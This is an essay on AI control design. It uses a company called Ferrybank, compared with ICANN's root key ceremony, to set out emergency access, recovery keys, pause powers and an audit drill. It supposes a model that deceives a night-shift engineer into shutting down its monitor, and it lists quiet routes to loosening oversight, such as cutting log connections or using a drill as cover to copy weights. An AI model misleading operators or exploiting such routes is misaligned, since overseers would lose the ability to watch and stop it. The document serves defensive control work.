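Two months after the lock failed, the pandemic kept the outside officers at home. ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) set out a plan for four of them to send their credentials to trusted surrogates near Los Angeles. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) explains that the surrogates were ICANN staff. The ceremony still had its quorum of credentials, but everyone using them worked for the organisation that the outside officers were supposed to check.

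Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a technical mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system. He had a point, since an organisation that can replace its outside approvers whenever they are unavailable depends on them less than it claims. In ICANN's favour, it discussed the options in public beforehand and took the contingency plans to its board. It also produced nine months of signatures at the ceremony instead of three, to avoid repeating the exception in the summer (The Register, 2020).

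IANA's policy requires five of seven people to rebuild the root key system from its backups, but only three of seven for ordinary use. Ferrybank originally made the mistake of requiring fewer people for an emergency change (one) than for an ordinary change (two).

Ferrybank's new emergency access is much narrower. The platform engineer can still act alone to restart a server, restore an approved version of a program or switch customers to a fallback. She cannot use emergency access to change the monitoring, move weights or grant the model a tool, and it is hard to think of an emergency in which she would need to. If the monitor breaks, she can pause the model. If the model lacks a tool for an urgent job, a person can do the job. Ferrybank can also approve a second storage site for the weights in advance, in case a data centre is at risk of flooding.

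If the approval system fails and locks everyone out, Ferrybank can open it with three recovery keys, kept in sealed, numbered bags by people in different teams. All three keys are needed. Using them alerts every approver and the board, and the access ends after an hour. Somebody who took no part then checks what changed, and the company replaces the keys. IANA's staff do much the same after forcing a safe open. They check its contents, sign the log and repair or replace the lock. An operator who has been persuaded that there is an emergency can still declare one, but on her own she can do little more than restart some servers.

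If one of the three key holders is away, however, nobody can recover the system until that person returns. Ferrybank accepts this because the model can stay paused in the meantime. A hospital might prefer three keys out of five, as long as it also protects the two extra keys.

### Testing the power to stop

Any of Ferrybank's 40 employees may pause the model, but restarting it requires two of them. If each employee paused it needlessly once every two years, and each restart took two hours, the company would lose 40 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the model's running time. For most companies, that seems an acceptable loss in exchange for letting whoever first sees a problem act on it.

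A persuaded operator could also misuse the power to stop the model. She might pause it every few days until her colleagues approve the restart requests without reading them, then add a new permission to one. Ferrybank can prevent this by having each restart restore the exact settings from before the pause, so that any change needs its own request. If an employee keeps pausing the model, someone should talk to her, but she should keep the power because she may be right to pause it.

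In a more difficult test, the model tells a night-shift engineer that the monitoring program is leaking customers' private messages and that she must shut it down at once. This seems like something one person may do, since she would be stopping a program to prevent harm. The approval software should ignore the wording and check whether the command would let the model do anything it could not do before, or do anything without being seen. If so, the command loosens a restriction and needs approval.

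The test also catches less obvious cases. Cutting a network connection loosens oversight if the connection carries the model's logs. Cancelling a password does the same if the monitor uses it. Pausing an AI model can also loosen oversight if that model reviews another model's work.

The alleged leak might be real, however, and the engineer should not have to let it continue while she looks for a second person. Because the model stops whenever the monitor stops reporting, Ferrybank can let her shut down both together. This stops the leak, and the model gains nothing if it misled her. If the monitor also crashes once a month and takes ten minutes to restart, the model will be down for an extra two hours a year. To catch a monitor that is running but no longer detects violations, Ferrybank could carry out a harmless forbidden action every few minutes and stop the model if the monitor fails to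 report it.

### An audit drill

Ferrybank's table describes what the company thinks people can do. Twice a year, an auditor who reports to the board tests whether the table is true:

1. She exports the current permissions from every system, including the cloud provider's, and repeats the calculation. Any account that she cannot match to a living employee counts as a finding.
2. She asks each of the eight people to try, alone, to silence the monitor on a test model, copy a harmless marked file from the store that holds the weights, and give the test model a new tool. All 24 attempts should fail.
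3. She draws two approvers by lot, treats them as absent, and sees whether an honest request can still go through.
4. She asks everyone who holds a recovery key to produce it in its unbroken bag. The people who hold shares of the root key's backup have to prove possession every year in the same way.
5. She asks a night-shift employee, without warning, to pause the test model, and times it. She then has the model ask the employee to shut down the monitor.
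6. She checks who read the records of the failed attempts, and how soon.

If each of the 24 attempts takes two people an hour, the second step uses 48 hours of staff time, which is modest for a company of 40. The NSA's auditors tested in much the same way when they tried the rack doors.

One success in the second step shows that an invariant does not hold, even if the other 23 attempts fail. If all 24 fail, Ferrybank knows only that these people did not find a way to break an invariant that day. It could offer a reward for any route missing from the auditor's list, since the staff who use the systems every day are the most likely to know of one.

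A persuaded operator could also use a drill as cover by copying the real weights and saying that she was taking part. Ferrybank therefore keeps every control on during the drill and uses only files that the auditor has marked in advance. The approvers don't know the date, so they have to treat each request as real. Between drills, the company repeats the first step whenever somebody joins, leaves or changes jobs, because one new permission can undo all five repairs.
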